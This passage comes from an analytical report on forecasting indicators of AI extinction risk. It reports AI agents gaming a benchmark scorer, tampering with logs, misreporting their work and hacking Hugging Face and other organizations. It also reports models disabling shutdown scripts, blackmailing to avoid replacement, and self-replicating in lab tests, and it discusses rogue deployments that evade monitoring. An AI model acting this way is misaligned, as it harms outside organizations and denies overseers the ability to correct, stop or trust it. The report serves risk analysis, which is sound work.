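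Ume, also in the concerned group, would lower their estimate of extinction risk from 60% to 3% if an evaluator made this finding. Ume argued that people wouldn't let a powerful system try such things in an open environment. Even if they did, a misaligned system capable of passing the tests would be foolish to reveal itself when it couldn't take over. Ume therefore thought a system that passed would most likely be aligned and showing its abilities harmlessly.

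### Value of discrimination

FRI used a second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), because a question can be informative to two people without reducing their disagreement. VOD is the amount by which their disagreement should shrink, on average, once they learn the answer. A negative VOD means their disagreement should grow.

FRI measures disagreement between two estimates, a and b, with the same divergence D that it uses for the value of information:

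J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

The two terms measure what each person would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. Then

VOD = J(now) − [w × J(if yes) + (1 − w) × J(if no)]

where w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a yes. To get it, FRI multiplies their odds together, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated this for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The METR question was the best at narrowing disagreement for 49 pairs (33 for the in-depth version and 16 for the flash version). The runner-up, a question about AI that writes and deploys better AI without being asked, was best for only seven. But the METR question would leave many pairs disagreeing exactly as much as before, and a few disagreeing more.

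FRI illustrates the result with Blake and Yael, the pair with the median score:

| | Now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's estimate | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's estimate | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake gave a yes a 15% chance, which is odds of 0.176, and Yael gave it 31.5%, or odds of 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which converts to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore

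0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

FRI reports that the pair's expected gap falls from 22.7 points to 21.48, a reduction of 1.22 points or 5.35%. Measured in percentage points, the expected reduction is about one point. The difference seems to come from mixing two scales. The pair's disagreement falls about 5.3% on the logarithmic scale, from about 0.4928 to 0.4665, and FRI appears to have applied that percentage to the 22.7-point gap.

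The expected narrowing of the gap between Yael and Blake comes entirely from the possibility of a no. A yes would widen the gap by 7.6 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely move. Weighted by its probability, that adds 1.7 points to the expected gap. A no would narrow the gap by 3.5 points, which subtracts 2.7 after weighting. That narrowing would come from a fall in Yael's estimate, offset very slightly by a fall of 0.004 points in Blake's.

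The group medians show much the same thing, because the skeptics thought such a finding so unlikely that the tenfold increase in their risk estimate would add little to the expected convergence. FRI says the two groups would not meet midway between their estimates.

As with Riley and Claire, the result depends on whose probabilities you use. The expected gap hardly changes with Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes, but it falls to about 20.9 points with Blake's 15%. Blake can expect Yael to become less worried because Blake thinks Yael overestimates that chance.

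Being the "best question for narrowing the disagreement" is therefore a modest distinction, but it does reflect a real difference between the groups. The concerned group expected the demonstrations that the skeptics were waiting for, and soon enough that several more years without one would be reassuring.

### The evidence by the end of 2025

No evaluator had publicly reached the required conclusion by the end of 2025. METR came closest to addressing the question in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (August 2025). It considered a threat it calls rogue replication, in which AI systems maintain their own infrastructure, acquire resources and evade shutdown, which is close to FRI's list. METR concluded that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, fell well short of the abilities needed.

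*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into 20 families of tasks. The tasks cover how a model might obtain resources, get its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copy itself onto other computers and persist there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, but in only nine on the hardest variants. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

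Success on individual steps doesn't show that an AI system can complete the whole task. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of ten steps will get through all ten only about 35% of the time. Real shutdown attempts also involve people who notice what is happening and adapt. But each step that models master removes an obstacle, so *RepliBench* was good evidence of progress even though it was evidence against this indicator being met.

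Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two openly available models made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. They also reported that a system could use copying to avoid shutdown.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the models' files were already on the machine, and the researchers had given the models tools and told them to replicate. Copying files and starting a program is a real skill for an AI agent, but paying for computers elsewhere and keeping a copy running while somebody tries to remove it is much harder. The study didn't show the models acquiring resources in the world, and it tested shutdown avoidance only in a laboratory setup. Even if a panel accepted the Fudan group as a project similar to METR, it would have had to weigh the claim against the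 contrary findings from METR and the British institute. The question was still open at the end of 2025, and the evidence was not especially close to meeting the indicator.

### METR's 2026 assessment

The evidence changed considerably in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and told METR how they monitored these models.

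METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether they had the means, whether they might try, and whether their safeguards would have allowed it. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against security and monitoring.

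That is the closest any evaluator has come to answering FRI's question, and the result is mixed. An agent that can start a rogue deployment presumably has at least some of the abilities on FRI's list. But the deactivation criterion is more or less about robustness, and METR's answer on robustness was no. "Plausibly" is also too weak to meet the criteria, which require an evaluator to have established the abilities.

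METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The results of that exercise could affect whether this indicator is considered met more than any single incident would.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that METR's access let it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. But companies could withdraw silently before approving the release of their private information, and could redact or anonymize that information. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. This gives little reason to reject METR's conclusion, but an evaluator that depends on companies' cooperation may be slower to announce that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid deactivation.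 Eve had worried about the opposite bias, that an evaluator would be too quick to announce this.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, and had meant to isolate them from each other. METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research investigated.

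*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat on any task in the benchmark. They then spent days working together on ways to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. METR's full report of August 2026 says about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

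The agents' reason for the attack matters to anyone who doubts instrumental convergence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written before the investigation's findings came out, describes agents stealing solutions to the benchmark. METR later found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. On either account, they broke into an outside company to get a good score. This closely resembles the FRI moderator's example of a model that robs banks to become better at predicting text.

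There are reasons not to read too much into the resemblance. OpenAI had told these agents to hack, although not to hack Hugging Face. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also pointed to the report's estimate that around 30% to 40% of the benchmark's target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents facing an impossible task have a strong incentive to find another route. At least one agent recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part, so the behavior wasn't universal even among agents with similar tasks.

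The investigation was also narrow. According to METR's account, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI, looking mostly at activity from July 7 to 13. The LessWrong commenters complained that the investigators could answer only a fixed list of seven questions and could not run the model behind most of the activity. The investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's own models to read the transcripts. In one case, such a model's analysis did not spell out that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. These limits make it hard to know how typical the behavior was, or what the agents would have done if someone had tried to stop them.

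Other incidents suggest it wasn't entirely isolated. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more cases of misbehavior across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had described agents escaping test environments to cheat. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

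### Where the question stands in October 2026

Models can probably produce workable plans to replicate themselves, at least for small deployments under weak security. The Hugging Face breach adds little evidence that they can replicate, because OpenAI had started all 1,200 agents itself, and finding each other on a message board doesn't count as replication.

The breach matters most for the criterion on gaining resources. Without being asked to, the agents used stolen credentials to get into a real company's systems. FRI's definition includes digital resources, but only those a model needs to operate and replicate. Access that helps with a test isn't the same as a lasting supply of money or computing power.

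The evidence that AI can avoid deactivation is the weakest of the three. METR judged in its spring assessment that agents couldn't make rogue deployments highly robust. OpenAI says that after the July breach it deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and there is no sign that the model managed to prevent this. METR also found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans. However, the breach wasn't much of a test, because OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the attack, so nobody was trying to shut them down for that reason during the attack.

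**Realistic conditions.** An attack on an outside company easily meets this standard for whatever abilities it demonstrates.

METR is the organization FRI named, so no panel would need to decide whether it qualifies. But METR hasn't concluded that models can do all three things (replicate, gain resources and avoid deactivation), and in its most relevant statement it denies that they have a strong form of the ability to avoid deactivation.

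The question is therefore still open. The deactivation criterion requires that AI systems "successfully resist attempts to shut them down", and going unnoticed is different from surviving an attempt at removal. The easiest reading would count the criterion as arguably met because a small deployment could survive for a while if nobody noticed it, but that stretches the wording too far.

The incidents may matter to some skeptics even without a positive finding from an evaluator. Blake distinguished between a model that testers push into displaying an ability and one that acts unprompted in the wild, and thought the second much less likely. The agents in July did some of what he meant by the second. James could reply that nobody died and that OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, much as he had predicted people would react. FRI has not published new forecasts from either of them.

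If the question resolves no at the end of 2030, that would also be weaker evidence than participants expected in 2023. The concerned group planned to lower its estimates because several years would have passed without these dangerous abilities becoming apparent, but some of them now have. If the question resolves no only because models still can't survive a determined effort to shut them down, Yael would have much less reason to drop to 19.4%. Most of the expected narrowing between the groups depended on that drop.

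## Developers disabling an AI system because it sought power

The skeptics' fourth-ranked near-term indicator is about what AI companies do, unlike the METR question, which is about an evaluator's conclusions. Events in 2026 came much closer to meeting this indicator than the METR one.

### What would count as a yes

FRI calls the question "Power-seeking shutdown". It asks whether, by 2030, AI developers will attempt to disable or destroy an AI system that they built themselves and that cost at least $10 million to develop, after it shows at least one instance of "power-seeking behavior". The developers can act by choice or because a regulator compels them. Seven kinds of behavior qualify, provided the system does them autonomously:

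- requisitioning a large amount of computing power
- opening or taking control of a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- attempting to manipulate people into acting on its behalf
- infiltrating the control system of infrastructure or a factory
- acquiring, seizing control of or interfering with weapons
- taking steps to spread itself, or to get around attempts by its developers or users to curtail its activities
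- hacking or carrying out cyberattacks

This is a very mixed list. Seizing a weapons system and talking somebody into clicking a link would count equally.

The wording requires the developers to act after the behavior, but not because of it. If a company retired a model because it was too expensive to run, a month after the model hacked someone, that would count, though presumably no forecaster had that in mind. FRI also doesn't define "disable", which could mean anything from deleting a model to switching it off for a week.

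### Why such a small change ranked fourth

FRI asked three other questions about the same broad idea. These are the medians for all four:

| Question | Skeptics: chance | If yes | If no | Concerned: chance | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking system | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 30% | 30% | 17.78% |
| AI shows sustained deception of experts | 5% | 0.22% | 0.10% | 15% | 18% | 21.33% |
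| Four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence | 14% | 0.15% | 0.10% | 65% | 21% | 21% |
| Scientists in other fields agree with the hypothesis | 30% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 50% | 21% | 21% |

Going from 0.12% to 0.20% is a small change. Someone whose answers on the shutdown question matched the skeptics' medians would start with an extinction risk estimate of about 0.124%. By FRI's formula, a yes would be worth 85 millionths, or 4.3 millionths after multiplying by its 5% probability. The possibility of a no adds 0.3 millionths, for a total of about 4.5 millionths, or 0.11% of the most they could learn. The published medians are lower, at 1.7 millionths and 0.04%.

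The question ranked fourth mainly because the skeptics thought most of the very alarming events were too unlikely to score well. They thought a shutdown was five times as likely as a METR finding and twenty times as likely as two escalating disasters.

The shutdown question's rank is also fragile, since the scores in fourth and thirteenth place differ by a factor of only about five. It ranks sixth by percent of maximum. When FRI recalculated the scores with the concerned group's probabilities, the question's score rose only from 1.7 to 5.9 millionths and it dropped well down the list, because even a skeptic who expected a shutdown wouldn't learn much from one.

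One likely reason for the small change is that a shutdown is evidence both for and against the skeptics' views. An AI system sought power, which many skeptics doubted would happen by default, but its developers noticed and disabled it, as the skeptics expected. This explanation is partly a guess, because FRI didn't collect detailed reasons for its ten-minute forecasts, but it fits what several skeptics wrote on the project's forum.

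### The deception question

In the question it labels "Power-seeking", FRI asks whether, by 2030, there will be a significant, concrete example of power-seeking by a large state-of-the-art model. The example must show "actual capability for sustained deception of human experts", so the question has little to do with acquiring power. FRI doesn't say how long the deception must last or whether the experts should know that they are being tested.

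Deception came tenth for the skeptics, at 0.47 millionths. Using the concerned group's probabilities raises it to 27 millionths and sixth place. The concerned group's median probability was only three times the skeptics', which can't explain the whole increase. Presumably some skeptics who would have reacted strongly to a yes thought that outcome very unlikely.

Strangely, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe is lower if the deception happens than if it doesn't. Its members may have reasoned that any example that becomes public is one that somebody caught. The difference could also be an artifact of calculating each median separately, since the question was worth only 0.08% of the maximum to this group.

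### Papers and panels

The other two questions are about the theory of instrumental convergence itself. One is whether by 2030 there will be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different domains independently demonstrating the subgoals the theory predicts. The other is whether at least 40% of a hypothetical panel of 100 experts, divided evenly among evolutionary biologists, complex systems researchers, neuroscientists and anthropologists, would agree that a sufficiently intelligent agent will usually try to preserve itself and gather resources, possibly without limit.

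The median value of information was zero for both questions in both groups, so at least half of the skeptics who answered would not change their estimates at all, even though the medians in the table differ slightly between yes and no answers.

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the wording was partly to blame. Ume, in the concerned group, thought that such examples were "not very difficult to demonstrate". Wesley, also in that group, wanted to know who would judge what counted, and called the forecast "essentially meaningless" without an answer. Gus expected more papers like the one he had reviewed, and drew a different lesson from them: "To me this just means AI will not be trusted to be agentic". (Companies have since given AI agents a great deal of freedom, so that prediction has aged badly.)

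But better wording might not have helped much, given an argument that Eve, a skeptic, had with Wesley on the forum that April. Eve quoted an essay by Andrei Plakhov, an AI technical lead at the Russian company Yandex, about the standard thought experiment in which a factory owner tells a superhuman AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and it kills everyone to avoid being switched off and to use the Earth's resources. Plakhov thought this depended on a goal without limits, which no competent engineer would set. Machine learning relies on regularization, which makes a small or simple solution part of the goal. A real system would be trained to make plenty of paper clips in a limited time and on a limited budget, with rewards that level off. It would then score better for making a billion clips in six months than a quadrillion in a year.

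Plakhov conceded that this system could still steal, evade taxes and ignore safety rules to the point of killing workers. He only denied that it would have any reason to end the world.

Wesley made two main replies. The first was that the AI researcher Turner's mathematical result, that many kinds of agent tend to seek power, applies even to agents without unlimited goals, including those whose rewards level off and those that can optimize only so far. The second was that stealing resources and taking control of the world might be the same kind of behavior at different levels of power, since *Homo sapiens* displaced the other human species without having infinite goals.

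Eve was not persuaded, and said that AI systems find shortcuts all the time. Eve's examples were game-playing bots that finish a level by an unintended route, or that don't move at all because of how their designers set up the scoring. Eve expected more such behavior and saw no path from it to extinction.

Four more papers showing AI systems stealing or cheating to reach a goal would do little to settle this dispute, because Eve already accepts that they do this and Wesley thinks the theory holds regardless. Eve and Wesley disagree about what happens when a much more powerful system behaves this way, and no experiment on a weaker system can show that directly.

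Another skeptic, Dean, complained that one of the papers Wesley cited was speculative and contained no evidence of actual behavior, which suggests that an experiment might have changed Dean's view. Yet Dean also wrote that in a general AI, instrumental convergence and power-seeking would be "positive attributes that contribute to AI's liveliness and sentience", and proof of instrumental convergence would not be bad news to someone who believes that.

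The panel of scientists was even less likely to persuade anyone. Skeptics who discounted alignment researchers' opinions had little reason to defer to anthropologists on the same subject. An evolutionary biologist could also agree with the statement because it describes animals well, while knowing nothing about AI training. The question can't resolve before January 1, 2030, when the results are due, and someone has to run the survey.

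One skeptic raised their estimate of the risk from instrumental convergence to 4% after discussing the hypothesis with someone whose overall risk estimate was higher than the skeptic had assumed. The skeptic later lowered the estimate, finishing the study at 2%, because they expected regulation of open-source work to slow AI progress.

### Why a developer's decision counted for more

One example raised in the discussion of what Blake would count as good evidence was a model that robs banks. FRI's moderators asked whether another would be a useful indicator: someone asks an AI system to do something harmless, such as making a dinner reservation, and it then tries to copy itself widely, gather resources and avoid being shut down.

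Blake called this indicator "somewhat useful". Seeing it happen would not have a huge effect, because Blake already found some risk from instrumental convergence plausible, and because a limited warning might make people more careful. But definitive proof that power-seeking AI had caused real harm in the physical world would "move the needle marginally". It would suggest that several reassuring theories were failing: that models trained on human data would be less prone to the problem, that engineers would build in appropriate safeguards, and that people wouldn't "release a car without working brakes". If the harm continued or escalated, Blake's estimate would rise further, but still not radically.

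By this standard a paper is weak evidence, since it can show that a model will misbehave in a laboratory without showing that any safeguard has failed in practice. A shutdown doesn't prove physical harm either, but it at least involves a real and expensive system whose behavior alarmed its developers.

Incentives probably also make a developer's decision to disable its own system more credible than a paper, at least if the system is valuable. Researchers gain from publishing a striking demonstration, while the developer loses money and admits that it built something it couldn't trust. In 2023, Xander, in the concerned group, mentioned estimates that GPT-4 cost around $40 million to train, so a $10 million system was a substantial asset. The $10 million threshold is a much weaker test now that the leading companies have far more money and train many models that they never sell.

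### Experiments on shutdown and self-preservation

Two experiments from 2025 are obvious candidates for the list of four demonstrations. In one, Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave language models a series of simple math problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they finished. Some models rewrote or disabled the script so they could continue, in some cases despite an instruction to allow the shutdown.

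Resisting shutdown looks like a convergent subgoal, because a model can't finish its task once someone has switched it off. However, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that the models had received conflicting instructions. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. That makes the result look more like confusion about which order to follow than a drive to survive, though the model disables the off switch in either case.

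The other experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which gave 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models blackmailed him. Others leaked confidential documents in a related test.

Blackmail to avoid replacement is a clearer case of self-preservation, but the setting was more contrived. The experimenters planted the compromising emails and deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself or its goal. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it had seen no such behavior in real use. However, Anthropic's own model resorted to blackmail much more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it described the situation as a test, which makes the result harder to dismiss as play-acting.

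Both experiments first appeared without peer review, Palisade's as a preprint and Anthropic's as a company report, so neither counted toward the four required examples in that form. A strict judge might also treat them as a single domain, since both tested language models working as computer agents. A generous judge could probably find four examples by 2030 in published work on language models and game-playing systems. The question is still open. The concerned group's forecast of 65% looks more sensible than the skeptics' 14%, but most of the skeptics said a yes would not change their estimates of extinction risk.

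### Whether a developer has already done it

Hacking is on FRI's list of qualifying behavior, and there were several cases by late 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that, besides breaching Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare system, a community-run packaging service for the Ruby programming language and a German coding forum. They also targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It remains uncertain whether OpenAI disabled anything afterwards.

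The main model involved in the July breach is the best candidate. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model, which is an attempt to disable a system on any ordinary reading. If GPT-4 cost around $40 million, an advanced OpenAI model from 2026 almost certainly cost more than $10 million. The model had also just taken part in a cyberattack.

There are two reasonable objections to counting this indicator as met. One is that the agents did not act "autonomously" when they went further than OpenAI had asked, because OpenAI had set them hacking tasks. The other is that encryption preserves the model, so OpenAI could bring it back, and may have locked it away partly as evidence. Neither objection seems to make "no" the more natural answer, since the question requires only an attempt to disable the system, not its permanent destruction. The indicator is at least **arguably met**. A statement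 from OpenAI that it has permanently retired the model would largely settle the question, as would a ruling from FRI that temporary deactivation is enough.

In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company stopped the affected training run and temporarily halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable systems while it investigated. Getting around a developer's restrictions is on the list of power-seeking behaviors, and it was clearly the reason for the response. The wider halt does not count as disabling a system for seeking power, because it covered systems that had not done anything wrong, and pausing systems while engineers improve the safeguards is not much like disabling them. The stopped run is harder to classify. It could count if OpenAI discarded the partly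 trained model, but probably should not if OpenAI restarted from a saved copy. OpenAI's earlier pause, after the July breach, also suspended training without disabling any particular model.

OpenAI had planned to release **GPT-6.1 Astra** in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

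OpenAI canceled a release but did not disable a system, despite headlines about scrapping and cancellation. Engadget reports that the company will use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 and will train it further to reward correct behavior. The link to power-seeking is also weak. Using outside tools without permission could count as getting around a user's limits, but misreporting finished work isn't on FRI's list. This indicator is not met unless OpenAI later deletes or locks away the model.

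The case is more relevant to instrumental convergence than to shutdowns. Astra had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the work is finished. Jain told the Wall Street Journal, according to Digital Trends, that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If training that makes an agent persistent also makes it treat a user's limits as obstacles, that would roughly match the hypothesis. But OpenAI has not yet identified the cause, so the connection is only plausible.

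Astra doesn't resolve the deception question either, because the question requires a demonstrated ability to keep experts fooled, and OpenAI's testers discovered that the model was misreporting its work. Eve had called it "fantastical" that an ordinary language model could become deceptive and hide this until its release, and so far she can point out that OpenAI found the problem before then.

Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks used to train a model, so pausing one doesn't disable the model. The pause would count toward this indicator only if Anthropic had also withdrawn a particular system after it misbehaved.

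A regulator could still force a developer to disable a system. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Even if he wins, an order restricting future training would not disable an existing system, so it wouldn't meet the criteria by itself. As of early October 2026, no developer appears to have announced that it had permanently destroyed a model for seeking power.

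If FRI did accept the July deactivation, the median skeptic's stated estimate of extinction risk would be 0.20%, and the concerned group's median would be 30%. This would put the groups further apart in percentage points, although FRI had calculated that this question would narrow the typical pair's disagreement by about 2% on average.

The skeptics might reasonably raise their estimates less than they said they would. They were imagining a rare event, and a developer that locks away one model among many has given up less than they probably pictured. However, the incidents raise a problem for Blake's remark about the car. OpenAI did decline to release Astra, much as Blake would have predicted, but its agents broke into other organizations' systems during testing, before anyone had to decide whether to release them.

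## Deaths caused by AI and elections swung by AI

OpenAI's agents broke into several organizations in 2026, but there are no reports that anyone died as a result. Four of FRI's questions are about more serious harm: mass deaths or damage, deadly cyberattacks, and an AI system swinging an election on its own initiative. They include the skeptics' largest red flag, the pair of escalating disasters.

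### What each question requires

- **Warning shot:** by 2030, an AI system causes more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion of damage, within a three-day period.
- **Escalating warning shots:** by 2030, AI causes an event, or a series of related events, that kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion of damage within three days. Within three years of that, AI causes another that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $10 billion of damage within three days.
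- **Cyberattacks:** at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 rely on AI, and an external cybersecurity breach causes the death or injury of at least 100 people before 2030.
- **Democratic influence:** AI must be found, by 2030, to have "autonomously and intentionally changed or heavily influenced" the outcome of an election in a democracy. It doesn't count if humans intentionally directed this.

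Damage of $1 billion followed by $10 billion would satisfy the escalating question even if nobody died, though Rosenberg and colleagues describe it as being about AI that kills large and increasing numbers of people. Software failures can reach the lower figure without any AI. The insurer Parametrix estimated that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed millions of computers in July 2024, cost large American companies about $5.4 billion. The three-day limit clearly applies to damage, but the escalating question may let deaths accumulate over a longer series of events.

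FRI collected flash and in-depth forecasts on escalating disasters, and the in-depth version defined what it means for AI to cause one. Harm counts if AI acts autonomously, or if the harm would not have been possible without major advances in AI. For example, a terrorist attack would count if AI was used to build a much more dangerous bioweapon than the terrorist could otherwise have obtained, but the use of AI drones in Ukraine would not, because similar violence could plausibly have happened without them. The test is otherwise the same as in FRI's long-run question: more than 80% of a panel must believe that the event would have fallen short of the thresholds without AI developments after 2022.

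Counting misuse of AI fits the skeptics' concerns, because their median probability that people would deliberately use AI to cause extinction by 2100 was 0.03%, slightly above the 0.02% they gave to AI itself causing it intentionally. The concerned group's medians were 0.5% for deliberate misuse and 12% for AI causing extinction intentionally.

Blake noticed that a wide range of events could meet this kind of causation test. When discussing the chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity, Blake found it hard to think of a disaster that large this century, other than an asteroid strike, that wouldn't involve AI in a major way.

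FRI also ruled out financial losses such as falls in share prices. Without that rule, the thresholds could have become almost meaningless. For example, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model.

The cyberattack question never got this kind of attention. It mentions AI only in the half about expensive attacks, so the breach that hurts 100 people need not involve AI. It also leaves unclear how much an attack must depend on AI to "rely" on it, and whether the ten attacks are the most expensive in history or only since 2023.

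### The skeptics' answers

These are the medians for both groups:

| Question | Skeptics: chance | If yes | If no | Concerned: chance | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% | 17% | 32% | 22% |
| Escalating, flash | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% | 9% | 37% | 23.33% |
| Escalating, in-depth | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% | 5% | 17% | 23.38% |
| Cyberattacks | 10% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 20% | 21% | 21% |
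| Democratic influence | 0.3% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 2% | 20% | 20.90% |

The election figures come from FRI's tables, but its discussion of red flags gives a 0.4% chance of a yes and an extinction risk estimate of 1.5% afterwards. The figures may differ because an even number of skeptics answered, which would put the median between two people. FRI says that for some other results it took the lower of the two middle forecasters instead of averaging them. If the middle answers were 1% and 2%, for example, taking the lower would give 1% and averaging would give 1.5%. With either figure, the median would rise at least tenfold.

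An election swung by AI would barely change the concerned group's estimates of extinction risk. FRI suggests that it mattered to the skeptics because many of them doubted that AI systems would seek power by default. The concerned group presumably already believed that they would, so it had less to learn. Replacing the skeptics' probability of such an election with the concerned group's 2% raises the question's value of information for the skeptics from 3.4 to 44 millionths, the third highest.

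The skeptics thought the cyberattack outcome was the most likely of the four, but the median skeptic's value of information for it was zero. They gave no detailed reasons because this was a flash forecast. A likely reason is that if criminals use AI as a tool to attack a hospital, their success is weak evidence about whether AI systems will pursue dangerous goals of their own.

### Why the least likely events would matter most

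Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. Under the rule about averages, a skeptic at 0.1% who would go to 1.3% after two escalating disasters can't give those disasters more than a 7.7% chance. But the median skeptic gave them only 0.25%, about a thirtieth of that limit, so most of the doubt that they will happen must have another cause.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this effect to two of the skeptics' beliefs that such disasters would contradict: that AI was unlikely to do people substantial harm by 2030, and that society would respond well to early signs of harm. These beliefs help keep the skeptics' estimates of extinction risk low, so losing both at once would raise the estimates considerably.

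Individual skeptics gave reasons for each belief. Ash argued that violence has risks and drawbacks for whoever uses it, which is one reason predators choose carefully what to attack and when. Hank expected people to try to shut AI down if its behavior grew more harmful. Blake thought humans had "a far stronger collective sense of self preservation" than the concerned group appeared to believe.

One skeptic raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 0.12%, partly because they thought AI tools might become so useful that people would depend on them. People would then be less likely to regulate these tools or keep them out of places where they could cause harm.

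The forecasts themselves are weaker evidence of faith in society's response. A pair of escalating disasters would almost always include one large enough to be a warning shot. In the flash versions, the skeptics gave a warning shot a 3% chance and such a pair a 0.2% chance, which implies that only about one warning shot in 15 would be part of a pair. The concerned group gave them 17% and 9% chances, which implies about one in two.

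That looks like a large disagreement about whether people would learn from the first disaster. However, anyone who expects few disasters will also expect few repeats. If disasters struck independently at a steady rate, a 3% chance of at least one would imply only about a 0.05% chance of two. The skeptics' 0.2% is higher than that, so they may even have thought that one disaster made another more likely. (The comparison is rough, because the first disaster in the pair has a lower damage threshold.)

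In the flash forecasts, a second disaster also made little difference. One disaster would put the median skeptic's estimate at 0.25%, and two would put it at 0.32%. The jump to 1.3% appears only in the in-depth version. The skeptics may have needed an hour to think through what a failure to respond would mean, or the stricter rules on causation may have made a yes outcome seem more serious.

### Deaths and damage so far

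No known AI incident had caused close to 10,000 deaths by the end of 2025, and none appears to have done so since. In April 2024, the US road safety regulator linked Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes, which is far too few, and much of that technology predates 2022. Several families have sued OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that chatbots contributed to their relatives' suicides. These deaths involve newer technology, so they might pass the causation test, but there are also far too few of them.

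War is the only setting where the death toll is clearly high enough. *+972 Magazine* reported in April 2024 that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The military denied using AI to identify militants. The war killed far more than 10,000 people, and one could argue that faster target selection allowed many more strikes. But FRI's treatment of drones in Ukraine strongly suggests that these deaths would not count, since an air force could have bombed Gaza on a similar scale without Lavender. It's hard to imagine more than 80% of a panel concluding that they do count.

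The damage threshold is easier to meet, but no public estimate appears to put the cost of any AI incident, including the July breach of Hugging Face, near $1 billion. Both disaster questions are therefore **open**. A yes on the escalating one has become less likely simply because two events would now have to happen within little more than three years.

The cyberattack question is also open, although one of its two conditions, the one on casualties, may already have been met. A 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, contributed to one patient's death. British news outlets reported that well over 100 patients were harmed, most of them mildly. Nothing suggests that the attack relied on AI, but the casualty condition doesn't require AI involvement.

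The part about expensive attacks is further from being met. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. That attack plainly relied on AI, but spying of this kind rarely ranks among the costliest attacks. The ten most expensive attacks also can't be known until the deadline.

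### Elections and persuasion

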